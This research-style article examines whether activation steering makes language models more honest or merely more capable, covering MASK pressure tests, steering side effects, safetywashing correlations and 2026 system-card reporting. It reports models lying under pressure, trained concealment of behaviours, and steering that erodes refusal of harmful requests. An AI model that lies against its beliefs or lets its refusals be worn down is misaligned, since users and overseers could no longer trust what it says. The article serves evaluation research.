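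In tests with two options, a preference for one answer can cause the same confusion. In Jayabahu's game, pushes along the ally-only direction generally moved the rate of truthful answers in opposite directions for secret values 0 and 1, as such a preference would. One push left the model truthful on just 16% of rival trials where the value was 1, which looks like a successful sign reversal if those trials are considered alone. A valid reversal has to take the rate of truthful answers below chance for both values.

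The published steering experiments on MASK have only pushed models towards honesty. When Cho and colleagues reversed their correctness direction, Qwen2-7B's error rate on TruthfulQA rose by only five points, far too little to tell whether the model was deliberately avoiding correct answers or its abilities were damaged. A failed reversal would also be weak evidence that a direction isn't honesty, since a dishonest model may lie only when it has something to gain.

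### Do pressure tests really measure honesty?

The comparison only works if the model has a belief to contradict. Ren and colleagues repeat questions, which removes many unstable answers, and larger models pass these consistency checks more often. A model's statements under pressure also vary between runs. Llama-3.3-70B lied on 44.9% of examples in a single run, but on 58.8% when a lie in any of ten runs was counted. The judge makes errors too. Its lie labels matched human labels in 86.4% of 150 checked examples. Errors at a constant rate can't explain a rise of more than 20 points, but steering could change a model's writing in ways that make the judge miss more lies. People should therefore check the labels for steered answers separately.

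A more serious objection is that pressure prompts may test obedience rather than honesty. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that a model cast as a deceptive character may only be playing a part, much as an actor doesn't lie by delivering false lines, and they give a MASK prompt as an example. Ren and colleagues tried to exclude fictional settings and direct orders to lie from MASK. They also asked GPT-4o, outside its role, whether its earlier reply had been truthful, and its admissions agreed with MASK's labels 83.6% of the time. This shows that the model could recognise the falsehoods, but it doesn't rule out role-playing, because an actor could recognise them too.

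The objection's point about intent to deceive is irrelevant if honesty only means saying what one believes. Its point about obedience still matters, because steering might raise MASK scores by making a model ignore its system prompt. The prompts used to find the direction for Llama-3.3-70B told the model either to report its mistakes or to deflect, so the direction could easily include resistance to bad instructions. A simple control would be to pressure the model to do something harmless, such as promote a dull product using only true claims. Honesty steering should not change whether the model complies.

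Tests that don't instruct the model to lie are also useful. The Llama-3.3-70B study applied its vector to models that other researchers had trained to hide a particular behaviour. An investigating AI agent found the behaviour in 83–91% of cases with steering, compared with 42–44% without it. Training had created the concealment, so disobedience to a system prompt can't easily explain the improvement.

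The study also steered the impostors in Among Us, a game in which they must lie to win. Their opponents' win rate rose from 49% to 95% with StTP and to 80% with StMP. The study attributes this to honesty on the grounds that neither method measurably reduced general ability, but StTP had lowered the same model's MMLU score by 16 points. Some of the impostors steered with StTP may have lost because they played badly, so the StMP result is more convincing.

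Finally, pressure or steering may change the belief itself. Smith and colleagues show that a prompt can sometimes change what a model appears to believe, so a model that contradicts itself between two contexts isn't necessarily lying. Ren and colleagues avoided prompts that offer new evidence for this reason. Steering carries a similar risk. If a vector made a model say "yes" to every yes-or-no proposition, with or without pressure, its answers would be useless, but they would always match its apparent beliefs, so the model would never lie by MASK's definition.

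A test would catch this if it measured the model's belief without steering (B₀) and with steering (B₁), as well as its steered statement under pressure (S₁). Greater honesty means that S₁ matches B₁ more often while B₁ stays the same as B₀. In the example of the model that always says "yes", S₁ matches B₁ every time, but B₁ differs from B₀ wherever the model used to believe "no". If B₁ moves towards the truth instead, steering has changed what the model knows or can recall, and MASK's accuracy score should rise.

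Some of Llama-3.3-70B's largest gains on MASK came on examples that state the relevant fact in the prompt. Those examples have no neutral questions, so changed answers to neutral questions can't have produced these gains, but evasion could have.

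## Can the honesty effect be separated from the capability effect?

Steering with a vector can improve a model's results on an honesty test such as MASK and also raise its exam score. Researchers can then measure what else the vector changes. They can also remove the component they suspect of raising the exam score and check whether the honesty effect remains.

### How do researchers measure specificity?

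Specificity is the degree to which an intervention changes the intended property and nothing else. Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, divide it into three kinds:

- General: the steered model keeps its fluency and its scores on unrelated tests such as MMLU.
- Control: it keeps properties closely related to the target.
- Robust: it keeps those related properties when prompts are misleading or adversarial.

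For each kind they report the change in a score m,

Δ = m(steered model) − m(unsteered model)

and count a large negative Δ as a failure.

In one experiment, they steered four chat models against a form of hallucination in which a model ignores the text it has been given. The steered models were supposed to follow a supplied passage even when it contradicted what they had learned. For example, one passage names Duke as the 1994 college basketball champions, although Arkansas won. To measure control specificity, they had the models answer from memory with no passage. To measure robust specificity, they had the models answer from memory despite an irrelevant passage, such as one about the 1996 champions. The table shows the changes in percentage points for a difference-of-means vector.

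| Model | Follows the passage | MMLU | No passage | Irrelevant passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | +17 | +7 | −1 | −21 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | +25 | −2 | −2 | −21 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | +10 | −5 | −5 | −18 |
| Gemma-2-2B | +14 | −5 | +2 | −13 |

The last column shows damage that is barely visible in the two before it. With an irrelevant passage, Qwen's accuracy fell from 25% to 4% and Gemma's from 14% to 1%. Steering apparently made the models rely on any passage, relevant or not.

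This target isn't honesty, since it rewards a model for repeating false text, but the same three checks would suit an honesty vector. A good control property would be willingness to change an answer when the user offers real evidence, because suppressing sycophancy can impair that willingness, as the title of *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) warns.

*SteeringSafety* combines side effects into one entanglement score. If y is the unsteered score on a test, y' is the steered score and N is the number of tests outside the target area, then

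entanglement = √[(1/N) Σ (y' − y)²]

Squaring removes the sign, so a five-point gain on every test gives the same entanglement as a five-point loss. The signed breakdown restores it by summing the losses and the gains separately:

entanglement² = harm² + benefit²

Suppose steering raises one score by 3 points and lowers another by 4. Entanglement is √(25/2) = 3.5, and the harmful share is 16/25, or 64%. Over all the experiments in *SteeringSafety*, the harmful share was 84.3%, although harmful changes outnumbered beneficial ones by only three to two. The harmful changes were therefore larger on average. The results for steering against hallucination were:

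| Affected area | Entanglement | Harm | Benefit | Harmful share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal of harmful requests | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 70% |
| Bias | 2.9 | 2.6 | 1.2 | 83% |
| Social behaviour, such as sycophancy | 4.2 | 3.4 | 2.6 | 62% |
| Reasoning | 1.1 | 1.1 | 0.3 | 91% |
| Epistemic integrity | 3.1 | 2.4 | 1.9 | 61% |
| Moral judgement | 6.9 | 6.5 | 2.2 | 90% |

Some of these vectors contrast right and wrong answers to factual questions, much as ITI does, yet they changed reasoning only slightly, and mostly for the worse. This is only weak evidence against an ITI-like gain, because those vectors barely reduced hallucination in two of the three models. The main setting also discarded any intervention that changed the model's predictions on ordinary prompts by more than a fixed amount.

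In one of the 18 combinations of steering target and affected area, benefit exceeded harm. Steering models to stop refusing harmful requests changed epistemic integrity by 6.6 points, and only 30% of that change was harmful. Epistemic integrity covers two-option TruthfulQA and a test of whether a model distorts a user's meaning when rewording a text. A vector aimed at compliance with harmful requests can therefore improve scores related to honesty.

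### Why do gains pass unnoticed?

Tests designed only to detect damage cannot detect an improvement. The 7-point MMLU gain on Llama-3.1-8B is larger than any of the three losses in the same column, but Goyal and Daumé mention only small losses in their discussion. The gain may be noise, since a 7-point loss on the same model in another experiment was not significant by their test. In their survey of earlier work, they also list ITI as checked only for coherent text, even though Li and colleagues had published its MMLU gain.

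*FaithSteer-BENCH* (Ding, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that tests steering at one fixed strength, has the same asymmetry in its capability check. A method passes if its average score on four general tests falls by no more than 2 points, so a rise of any size passes. The average can also hide a gain on one test. With one of the vectors built from a hallucination dataset, Llama-2-13B-Chat gained 4 points on MMLU and 1 on GLUE, a set of language tests, but lost 4 each on RACE and OpenBookQA. The average change was −0.75, so the vector would pass.

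A one-sided check makes sense for a developer who only wants to avoid breaking a model. It can't establish specificity, because a gain is as much a departure from "nothing else changed" as a loss. Papers should therefore report the signed change on every test, with a confidence interval. If steering corrects b answers out of n and spoils d, then

change = (b − d)/n

standard error = √[b + d − (b − d)²/n] / n

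Suppose one steering vector corrects 60 answers out of 1,000 and spoils 30. Accuracy rises by 3.0 points, with a 95% interval from 1.1 to 4.9. If a second vector corrects 260 and spoils 230, accuracy still rises by 3.0 points, but the interval runs from −1.3 to 7.3. The second vector also disrupts far more answers, which is a good reason to publish the numbers of corrected and spoiled answers as well as the difference.

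To support a claim that general ability stayed the same, the whole confidence interval for the change in score should lie within a range fixed in advance, such as −2 to +2 points. A non-significant change isn't enough, because almost any change is non-significant on a small test. If steering changes whether one answer in ten is correct, 500 questions give a margin of error of about 2.8 points, and a margin of 1 point requires about 3,800 questions. *SteeringSafety* used only 180 questions to test reasoning over long texts. On that test, a vector meant to reduce hallucination raised Llama-3.1-8B's score by 6.1 points, or 11 questions, and one meant to reduce bias lowered it by the same amount, but both results are weak evidence because the test was so small.

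### The removal experiment

Suppose the signed results show that an honesty vector v also raises MMLU, and researchers suspect that it contains confidence or correctness. They can try to take that component out:

1. Estimate a direction c for the suspected property, at the same layer as v, from examples in which honesty doesn't vary. For confidence, these could be sure and unsure correct answers to neutral questions.
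2. Steer with c alone. If this doesn't raise MMLU, c is a poor candidate for the cause of the gain.
3. Remove the part of v that lies along c:

   v' = v − (v·c / c·c) c

4. Steer with v and with v', and compare their effects on an honesty test and on MMLU at matched strength.

Take an example with two dimensions, where honesty lies along (1, 0). Let v = (2, 1) and let the confidence direction be c = (0.6, 0.8). Then v·c = 2 and c·c = 1, so

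v' = (2, 1) − 2(0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6)

The new vector is at right angles to c, but the removal cut its length from 2.24 to 1 and its component along the honesty axis from 2 to 0.8. The honesty effect shrinks because the honesty and confidence directions have a cosine similarity of 0.6.

The original vector, v = 1.25(1, 0) + 1.25(0.6, 0.8), mixes honesty and confidence equally. Removing only the added confidence would leave (1.25, 0). The projection subtracts 2c instead of 1.25c because it also removes honesty's component along c. Researchers can't subtract the right amount without already knowing the pure honesty direction, which is what they are trying to find.

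At the same α, v' pushes less than half as hard as v, so the MMLU gain could shrink just because the push is weaker. The comparison therefore needs matched strength. *Mechanistic Decoding of Cognitive Constructs in Large Language Models* (2026) rescales every vector to length 1 after removal. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* sets the size of each push in standard deviations of the activations. Neither method guarantees an equal effect on honesty. In the example, v' would have to be 2.5 times as long to recover its original honesty component, which would make it longer than v and perhaps more disruptive.

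If confidence and correctness are both possible confounds, researchers should remove their directions from v together by projecting v onto the subspace orthogonal to both. Removing them one at a time can add part of the first direction back to v, unless the two directions are orthogonal.

### What do the possible outcomes mean?

If the capability gain disappears but the honesty effect remains, the vector was probably a mixture, and its honesty effect doesn't depend on the part that raised the score. Xenos and colleagues got this kind of result with topics. Skewed examples had spoiled the steering, and removing the topic component restored it. Their own method, which needs no topic labels, did nearly as well, scoring 0.543 against 0.583 for removal with known topics. Its vector had a cosine similarity of only 0.071 with the topic direction.

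Trying to separate the two effects may also remove both. In *Don't Lose Focus*, steering worked by changing which earlier tokens the model attended to, and the same changes harmed its general performance. Removing directions that accounted for as little as 20% of the variation in the model's attention keys protected performance but largely eliminated the steering effect. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) reports a milder case, in which vectors taken from a model's answers steered less well without the component they shared with activations at the boundary before the answer.

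This outcome is ambiguous for an honesty vector. The apparent honesty effect may have been a confidence effect, or the projection may have removed real honesty, as in the worked example. Steering with c alone helps distinguish these explanations. If c reduces lying as much as v does, the case for a separate honesty component is weak. If c raises MMLU but barely affects lying, overlap between v and c is the more likely explanation.

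Sometimes both effects remain after an attempt to separate them. *Behavioral Couplings* (2026) examines steering vectors for one behaviour that also produce another. At each layer, it removed the second behaviour's direction from the first behaviour's vector, and the new vector could still produce both behaviours. Overlap between the two directions therefore couldn't fully explain the side effect.

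Goyal and Daumé tested a related method, which makes the target vector closer to perpendicular to a control direction. With irrelevant passages, accuracy still fell by 10 to 22 points, compared with 13 to 21 for the ordinary difference of means. When the aim was to stop models from refusing harmless requests, the method gave some protection, and safety against jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round refusals) fell by 9 to 25 points instead of 15 to 28. The comparison is imperfect because this method removes its vector from the activations, while the other adds one.

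A fourth possibility is that the honesty effect disappears and the MMLU gain remains. That would count against interpreting the vector as honesty, since its honesty effect would have depended on c while something else raised the score.

### How can the removal experiment mislead?

The confidence direction, c, can capture other traits just as the honesty vector can. If the confident examples are also more candid, c contains some honesty, and projecting out c removes that honesty too. Repeating the experiment with c built from several different sets of examples would show how much the result depends on the choice of examples.

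Other directions may carry the same information as c. After removing c, a researcher can train a new confidence probe on what is left and remove its direction too, but each round may remove more of the honesty effect. Two directions at right angles can also give correlated readings, as Ying and colleagues showed with their covariance-weighted similarity.

The formula guarantees that v' is at a right angle to the confidence direction only at the layer where the researcher adds it. Later layers can still turn the steering into a change in confidence. To check, researchers can estimate a confidence direction several layers later and measure whether steering with v' moves activations along it. If it does and MMLU scores still rise, the change in confidence is a plausible cause of the gain.

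Finally, Venkatesh and Kurapath showed that several vectors can produce the same behaviour. A successful removal therefore shows that some vector can improve honesty without raising the exam score, but not that this vector is the model's own representation of honesty.

That is still enough to show that the effects can be separated, and the variety of possible vectors makes separating them more likely. In *SteeringSafety*, two methods improved Llama-3.1-8B's factual accuracy by roughly half. One also reduced contradictions of the supplied text, while the other increased them. Both methods had the same target, so the choice of vector must have caused at least one of these side effects.

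### Which directions make good comparisons?

Removing a random direction from v is almost useless as a control because it hardly changes v. If activations have 4,096 dimensions, it removes on average 1/4,096 of v's squared length, whereas removing c in the worked example removed four fifths. Steering with v after removing a random direction would therefore still produce both effects.

A fairer control changes v by the same amount in a random direction. In the example, v' is at an angle of 63° to v, so researchers can build otherwise random vectors with that same angle to v and the same length as v'. If the MMLU gain disappears with v' but remains with these vectors, removing confidence is a good explanation for the loss. If the gain disappears with all of them, any large change to v would have removed it.

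Steering along unrelated concepts tests how often a meaningful vector raises MMLU by chance or through general disturbance. *Mechanistic Decoding of Cognitive Constructs* uses a weekday direction as a placebo and treats it the same way as the psychological factors it studies.

Ding and colleagues' benchmark can serve as a placebo test, though they didn't design it as one, because it covers eight behaviours. They steered Llama-2-13B-Chat with a difference-of-means vector for each behaviour, and its MMLU score rose by 2.4 points on average. The vector for preferring immediate rewards added 5 points and the one for self-awareness added 4, while the one for hallucination added only 1. The unsteered score varied by about a point between runs. On this model, a gain of two or three points from an honesty vector would be about average.

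### Dose-response curves

Testing a vector at only one strength (α) can make a good vector look useless or a harmful one look safe. *SwordBench* (2026), which tests steering in image models, notes that choosing α is hard when a vector must do well on several measures, because each may have a different best value. Ding and colleagues found that some methods respond unevenly as α grows, so they preferred strengths in a stable region over isolated peaks.

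The alternative is to measure both effects at several steering strengths. In this invented example, honesty is measured as the drop in a model's lie rate, and all changes are in percentage points.

| α | v: honesty | v: MMLU | v': honesty | v': MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +4 | +1.5 | +2 | 0.0 |
| 2 | +9 | +3.0 | +4 | −0.2 |
| 4 | +16 | +2.0 | +9 | −0.5 |

v' reaches the same 9-point honesty improvement at α = 4 as v does at α = 2, but MMLU falls by 0.5 points instead of rising by 3.0. This comparison at equal honesty shows that the effects are separable. Comparing the vectors at equal α would obscure this, because at α = 2 the removal seems to eliminate more than half of the honesty effect. Testing v at only one setting isn't enough either, because its MMLU gain shrinks as stronger steering starts to damage the model.

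Researchers must test honesty and general knowledge with the same settings. If they choose the best α separately for each test, they may report a combination of effects that no single model had.

### Does overlap with capability predict side effects?

It would be convenient to predict side effects from the vector alone, without running MMLU. For a small push, the change in the model's preference for the right answer over a wrong one is approximately

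α v·g

where g is the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the activation raises that preference fastest. A positive value predicts improvement and a negative one predicts damage.

Ding and colleagues average g over many questions and compute |cos(v, g)|. Taking the absolute value removes the sign, so the score doesn't show whether a vector should help or harm. The table compares this score with the actual change in general ability for the four refusal vectors they discuss. Their version of ITI uses the weights of a single probe at one layer.

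| Model | Vector | Overlap | Change in general ability (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Difference of means | 0.078 | +1.50 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | ITI | 0.086 | −11.25 |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | ITI | 0.020 | −6.00 |
| Gemma-7B | Difference of means | 0.007 | +0.25 |

Ding and colleagues suggest that ITI did more damage to the 7-billion-parameter model because it overlapped more with capability. But the two overlaps are nearly the same, and the ITI vector with an overlap of only 0.020 still caused a 6-point drop. How far each method moved the activations may matter more. They chose each method's strength to maximise its effect on the target behaviour and did not match the methods on this distance.

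Averaging the gradients also loses most of the information about individual answers. On a multiple-choice test, the gradient may point towards A on one question and C on the next. If each letter is right equally often, much of this cancels out. It would be better to compute α v·g for each question, keep the sign, and check the predictions against the answers that changed.

In Ong and colleagues' experiments, similarity between steering vectors predicted side effects poorly, and *Behavioral Couplings* found side effects that remained after the overlap was removed. But the topic experiment by Xenos and colleagues shows that overlap can matter a great deal when the examples are badly skewed. A large overlap is therefore a good reason to suspect contamination, but capability tests are still needed when the overlap is small.

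### Steering only when needed

Conditional steering also limits side effects, by leaving most prompts alone. It compares each prompt's activation with a stored vector and intervenes only if their cosine similarity is on the specified side of a threshold. *SteeringSafety* compared this with steering every prompt, both without the usual limit on how far predictions could move. For hallucination, conditional steering was usually the most effective setting and added only minor entanglement.

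Conditional steering didn't always work. Steering Llama-3.1-8B against contradicting the supplied text still made it more biased, less moral and more willing to answer harmful requests. When the target was bias, the condition was met too often because the bias prompts were too similar to ordinary ones.

Honesty may be hard for the same reason, because a question that leads a model to lie can look like any other question. In *SteeringSafety*, the condition for harmful requests had F1 scores of 0.89 to almost 1, compared with 0.70 to 0.95 for factual questions likely to cause hallucination. F1 combines the share of relevant prompts that the condition catches with the share of its detections that are right.

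Conditional steering can also make a capability test uninformative. If the condition never fires on MMLU questions, the score stays the same whatever the vector contains. To test whether the vector itself mixes honesty with capability, researchers have to remove the condition and steer on every question.

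## When does an honesty intervention count as safety progress?

Suppose a steering vector makes a model more honest and also better at exams. To call this safety progress, a developer has to show that the vector adds something that ordinary capability improvement would not. Ren and colleagues, in their study of safetywashing, use the term "differential safety progress" for techniques that improve a model's safety properties out of proportion to its other properties. A method that makes a model more truthful only by making it more knowledgeable doesn't meet that standard, because the next, larger model would probably bring the same improvement.

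### How closely do safety benchmarks follow capability?

In 2024, Ren and colleagues measured this for 27 base models and 26 chat models:

1. Collect every model's scores on 12 capability benchmarks, including MMLU, ARC and HellaSwag, and rescale each benchmark to mean 0 and variance 1.
2. Find the first principal component, the weighted combination of benchmarks along which the models differ most. Model i's capabilities score is Cᵢ = Σⱼ wⱼBᵢⱼ, where Bᵢⱼ is its rescaled score on benchmark j and wⱼ is that benchmark's weight.
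3. Rank the models by capabilities score and by a safety benchmark, and correlate the two rankings. The result is the safety benchmark's capabilities correlation.

The table gives some results for chat models, with higher scores always meaning safer and 100% meaning identical rankings.

| Benchmark | What a high score means | Capabilities correlation |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
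| TruthfulQA, multiple choice | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats demographic groups alike | 33.2% |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't repeat the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

TruthfulQA behaved almost like another capability benchmark. The capabilities score accounted for 70.8% of the variation in the chat models' results on the 12 benchmarks, which implies that a typical benchmark had a correlation of about 84% with the score (√0.708). In base models, TruthfulQA's correlation was lower, at 69.7%, compared with about 88% for a typical capability benchmark. More capable models were, however, more sycophantic, meaning they were more likely to tell users what they wanted to hear.

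### Why does the Brier score follow accuracy?

Calibration can look like a capability or a separate property, depending on the metric. On MMLU, the chat models' Brier scores had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, but their root mean square calibration error had a correlation of only 20.1%.

Let c be the model's confidence in an answer and a(c) the accuracy of all the answers it gives with that confidence. The RMS calibration error is the square root of the average of (a(c) − c)². The Brier score for the chosen answers adds a second term:

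Brier score = E[(a(c) − c)²] + E[a(c)(1 − a(c))]

where E means the average over all answers. The first term is the square of the RMS calibration error. The second, called refinement, is small when the model is nearly always right, however well or badly its confidence matches its accuracy.

A model that is always 60% confident and right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated, and its Brier score is 0 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. A model that is always 100% confident and right 90% of the time is overconfident by 10 points, but its Brier score is lower, and therefore better, at 0.01 + 0.09 = 0.10.

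Ren and colleagues acknowledge that the Brier score may isolate calibration when researchers compare techniques on a single model. That is true of techniques that don't change the model's answers, such as changing the temperature. But steering can change the answers, so a truthfulness vector could improve the Brier score just by raising accuracy. A developer who wants to claim better calibration should therefore report calibration error and accuracy separately.

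### Do the 2024 results still hold?

Newer work also links TruthfulQA to knowledge. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks and grouped the benchmarks by the concept each was meant to measure. Following an earlier benchmark collection, it put TruthfulQA under "knowledge" with MMLU. Benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability benchmarks than with others in their own group.

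Desai and colleagues also analyzed individual questions, assuming that a model's chance of answering correctly depends on its ability minus the question's difficulty. For each pair of benchmarks, they compared predictions that gave a model one ability for both with predictions that gave it a separate ability for each. For pairs of knowledge benchmarks, separate abilities improved the AUC by only 0.002 on average. Half of these pairs included TruthfulQA, so a model's performance on tests like MMLU seems to predict its TruthfulQA answers nearly as well as a separate ability would. For pairs of benchmarks on the same safety concept, the average improvement was 0.032.

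This shared ability may include skill at answering multiple-choice questions as well as knowledge. TruthfulQA and MMLU are both multiple-choice tests here. Among the benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusal, sharing an answer format predicted a high correlation better than measuring the same concept did. The main patterns held for both the 27 models released before October 2024 and the 26 released later.

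*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports another case in which the result depends on the choice of metric. The R-Judge test asks a model whether records of an AI agent's actions are unsafe. Balanced accuracy on this test correlated at 0.71 with MMLU, but specificity, the share of safe records that the model correctly passes, correlated at only 0.16.

The results also show that capabilities correlations from a handful of models are very unreliable. The correlation between specificity and MMLU was 0.85 across the first nine models but fell to 0.16 across 20. The correlation between two safety benchmarks went from −0.64 across seven models to +0.02 across 18.

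### What can a correlation across models say about one intervention?

A benchmark can mostly measure capability when researchers compare models and still respond to honesty when they steer one of them. Suppose a score S is the sum of a capability part and an unrelated honesty part, and that across models these have standard deviations of 10 and 7 points. The correlation between S and capability is then

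10 / √(10² + 7²) = 0.82

about the same as TruthfulQA's. Yet a vector that added 5 points of honesty and no capability would raise S by the full 5 points.

Evidence about an intervention has to come from the steered model itself. In the experiments by Skifstad and colleagues, most of the runs with the largest TruthfulQA gains lowered MMLU, whereas across models the two scores tend to rise together. Those vectors therefore didn't raise TruthfulQA scores by improving general knowledge.

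One way to apply the idea of differential progress to a single intervention is to subtract the gain that capability would predict:

excess gain = ΔS − bΔC

Here ΔS is the change in the safety score, ΔC is the change in a capability score, and b is the slope of S against C across models. ITI raised LLaMA-7B's multiple-choice TruthfulQA score by 3.1 points and its MMLU score by 4.5. If b were 0.5 (an invented value), the capability gain would account for 2.2 points of the TruthfulQA rise, leaving an excess of 0.9. This assumes that a capability gain from steering comes with the same change in TruthfulQA as an equal gain from ordinary progress. An MMLU gain from better exam technique, for example, might come with a different change.

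The formula can separate a benchmark gain from a capability gain, but it can't show that the benchmark measures honesty. Turner and Kurzeja's one-question vector for Gemini would pass this test easily, because it raised the TruthfulQA score and slightly lowered the MMLU score, yet their vectors seem mostly to help the model choose between TruthfulQA's options.

Ren and colleagues consider a rule that researchers should compare safety methods only on the same model, but doubt it would last. They argue that once a benchmark becomes popular, developers will be under pressure to raise the score in whatever way is easiest. They cite Google DeepMind's use of one part of the bias benchmark BBQ as a safety metric, although the benchmark's creators had included that part only for comparison. BBQ accuracy is still often the only bias result in recent commercial releases, even though Desai and colleagues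 found that it was more closely related to reasoning benchmarks than to other bias benchmarks.

This is a good reason to distrust leaderboards, where the models differ in many ways, but a weaker objection to a paper that steers one model and reports all the changes, good and bad.

### Criticism of the safetywashing argument

A commenter called shash42 criticized the study on the forum LessWrong, under a summary titled *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* by adamk, Ren and colleagues (2024). The commenter argued that the correlations reflect how AI has developed so far, not what the benchmarks measure. More capable models tend to be newer, and their developers may have put more work into safety. A benchmark's creator could also lower its correlation by testing more models with special safety training.

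The co-author adamk agreed that the correlations aren't causal and might not hold for future models. adamk sees them as a starting point for finding out which safety problems will persist as models grow, and thinks they make most sense among models trained in similar ways. This use is narrower than judging whether a particular intervention is safety research.

Another commenter, nostalgebraist, asked why the study considered the slope of a benchmark's scores against capability as well as the correlation. Once the correlation is known, the slope adds information only about how much the scores vary. adamk replied that when scores barely vary between models, a targeted safety method will usually stand out, even if the correlation is high. A 10-point gain from steering is more impressive on a test where models' scores span 5 points than on one where they span 50.

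In the exchange, adamk remarks that researchers should ideally find training methods that tie every safety property to capability. If they succeeded, every safety benchmark would correlate highly with capabilities, and this would be good news. A high correlation can therefore mean either that a benchmark measures only capability or that developers have learned to make capable models safe.

### Can a capability gain be good for safety?

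Some safety benefits depend on capability. A model that checks another model's work, like the judge in MASK, is more useful if it gets the facts right. A person relying on medical advice is safer with a correct answer, whether it came from greater honesty or better recall. Developers are also more likely to adopt an honesty method that leaves exam scores intact than one that lowers them sharply, as StTP did, because they compete on capability.

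These are good arguments for using such methods, but weaker ones for calling the capability gain safety progress. Ren and colleagues examined two tests used to study the supervision of very capable models, GPQA (graduate-level science questions) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). Scores on these tests had correlations of 77.7% and 88.8% with general capabilities, so they provide little information about supervision beyond what a general ability test would provide.

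More knowledge also increases the harm a model could do. The negative correlations for WMDP mean that more capable models knew more about biological, chemical and cyber weapons. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) gives the extreme example that GPT-5 may count as less safe than GPT-2 because only GPT-5 can help design weapons.

A gain in general knowledge shouldn't disqualify an honesty method. On MASK, models with more training compute tended to be less honest, and Ren and colleagues concluded that better honesty scores probably come from design choices and fine-tuning, not from capability alone. If a steering vector made a model contradict its beliefs less often, a simultaneous rise in its MMLU score would be a poor explanation for that improvement. The developer could then fairly claim progress on honesty and report the capability gain separately.

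### Can greater truthfulness weaken refusal?

A truthfulness method can also make a model less safe in other ways. *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment* (Mahmoud, Khalil and colleagues, 2025) applied ITI and TruthX to Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Both methods made the model's answers on TruthfulQA more accurate, but also made it more likely to comply with harmful requests.

They trained a very small set of added weights on wrong answers to TruthfulQA questions to get a single direction towards false answers. They then steered the model away from falsehood at increasing strengths. The last two columns show how often the model gave an unsafe reply to the harmful requests in two benchmarks.

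| Strength | TruthfulQA accuracy | Unsafe on AdvBench | Unsafe on StrongREJECT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14.4% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| 1 | 13.8% | 1.2% | 0.3% |
| 2 | 15.6% | 2.2% | 2.8% |
| 3 | 20.2% | 27.9% | 40.9% |
| 4 | 23.0% | 68.7% | 61.3% |
| 5 | 26.1% | 74.8% | 66.5% |

Nearly all the improvement in truthfulness came at strengths that badly damaged refusal. At strength 2, refusal was mostly intact, but accuracy rose by only 1.2 points. This may be why steering against hallucination had little effect on refusal in *SteeringSafety*, whose main setting excluded interventions that changed ordinary predictions too much.

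Honesty doesn't require a model to answer harmful requests, because refusing is both honest and truthful. The direction may therefore include something like willingness to answer, or the steering may disturb refusal in later layers. Steering in random directions at matched strength would help show whether refusal is simply fragile.

Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the same attention heads are involved in false answers and refusals. They switched off one head at a time and measured how the probabilities of right and wrong answers changed, then did the same for refusals and harmful replies. Many heads affected both. When they intervened on 20 of these shared heads, the model complied with harmful requests much more often. This confirms the heads help the model refuse, but it doesn't show that truthfulness and refusal are inseparable, because one head can carry several kinds of information.

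Their remedy protects refusal during fine-tuning. They use a sparse autoencoder to find features connected with refusal, then remove the part of each training update that lies along those features:

g' = g − Π(g)

where g is the original update and Π(g) is its projection onto the refusal features. With ordinary LoRA fine-tuning on everyday knowledge questions, the share of unsafe replies on AdvBench rose from 0.8% to 2.9%. With the protected version it was 0.6%, and average accuracy on seven general tests was only 1.3 points lower than with ordinary LoRA. These results come from fine-tuning on general questions, so it is unclear whether the same approach would let ITI or TruthX improve truthfulness without weakening refusal.

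Researchers should therefore report refusal results as well as MMLU scores for an honesty method. An entanglement score that covers several safety areas would also reveal the problem, if they measure it at the steering strength they intend to use.

### How do developers report honesty in 2026?

Anthropic reports honesty and factual accuracy separately. The April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which describes the model's safety tests, has a chapter on honesty and hallucinations. The chapter gives separate results for factual errors, false premises in questions, the MASK benchmark, and cases where the model invents a missing input, such as an attachment.

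*Honesty & Hallucinations*, a set of notes on that card, reports that the share of correct answers on a test of short factual questions rose from about 46% with an earlier Claude model to 70.2%. The score for honesty about false premises rose only from 76% to 80%. A developer who averaged the two scores could present what was mostly a gain in knowledge as a gain in honesty.

Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of the same model, reported that Mythos 5.1 was less honest under pressure than recent Claude models. It more often followed instructions to assert something it knew to be false when it judged the harm to be low. On factual questions without access to sources, it declined to answer less often than Mythos 5, so it gave more correct answers and more wrong ones. Counting only the correct answers would have made this look like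 an improvement, but its overall accuracy score was slightly lower than that of Mythos 5, though within the margin of error.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) opens with a seven-point safety overview that covers topics such as cybersecurity, alignment, resistance to jailbreaks and how easily people can monitor the model. None of the seven points presents factual accuracy as a safety gain. For refusals, OpenAI reports both how safely the model handles harmful requests and how helpful it is with legitimate ones, so a model can't score well just by refusing everything. Honesty results need a similar pairing, because a model can avoid false statements by declining to answer.

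System cards compare whole models, which differ in training data, size and many other respects, so even a well-separated honesty score can't show which change caused an improvement. A claim about an intervention needs results from the same model with and without it.

### What may a developer claim?

The wording of a claim should match what the experiment measured and the conditions it used. For example, *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* reports smaller MASK gains on questions about statistics than on known facts, and its score probably counts evasions as honest. The safest claim is therefore that the steered model lied less under the kinds of pressure in MASK.

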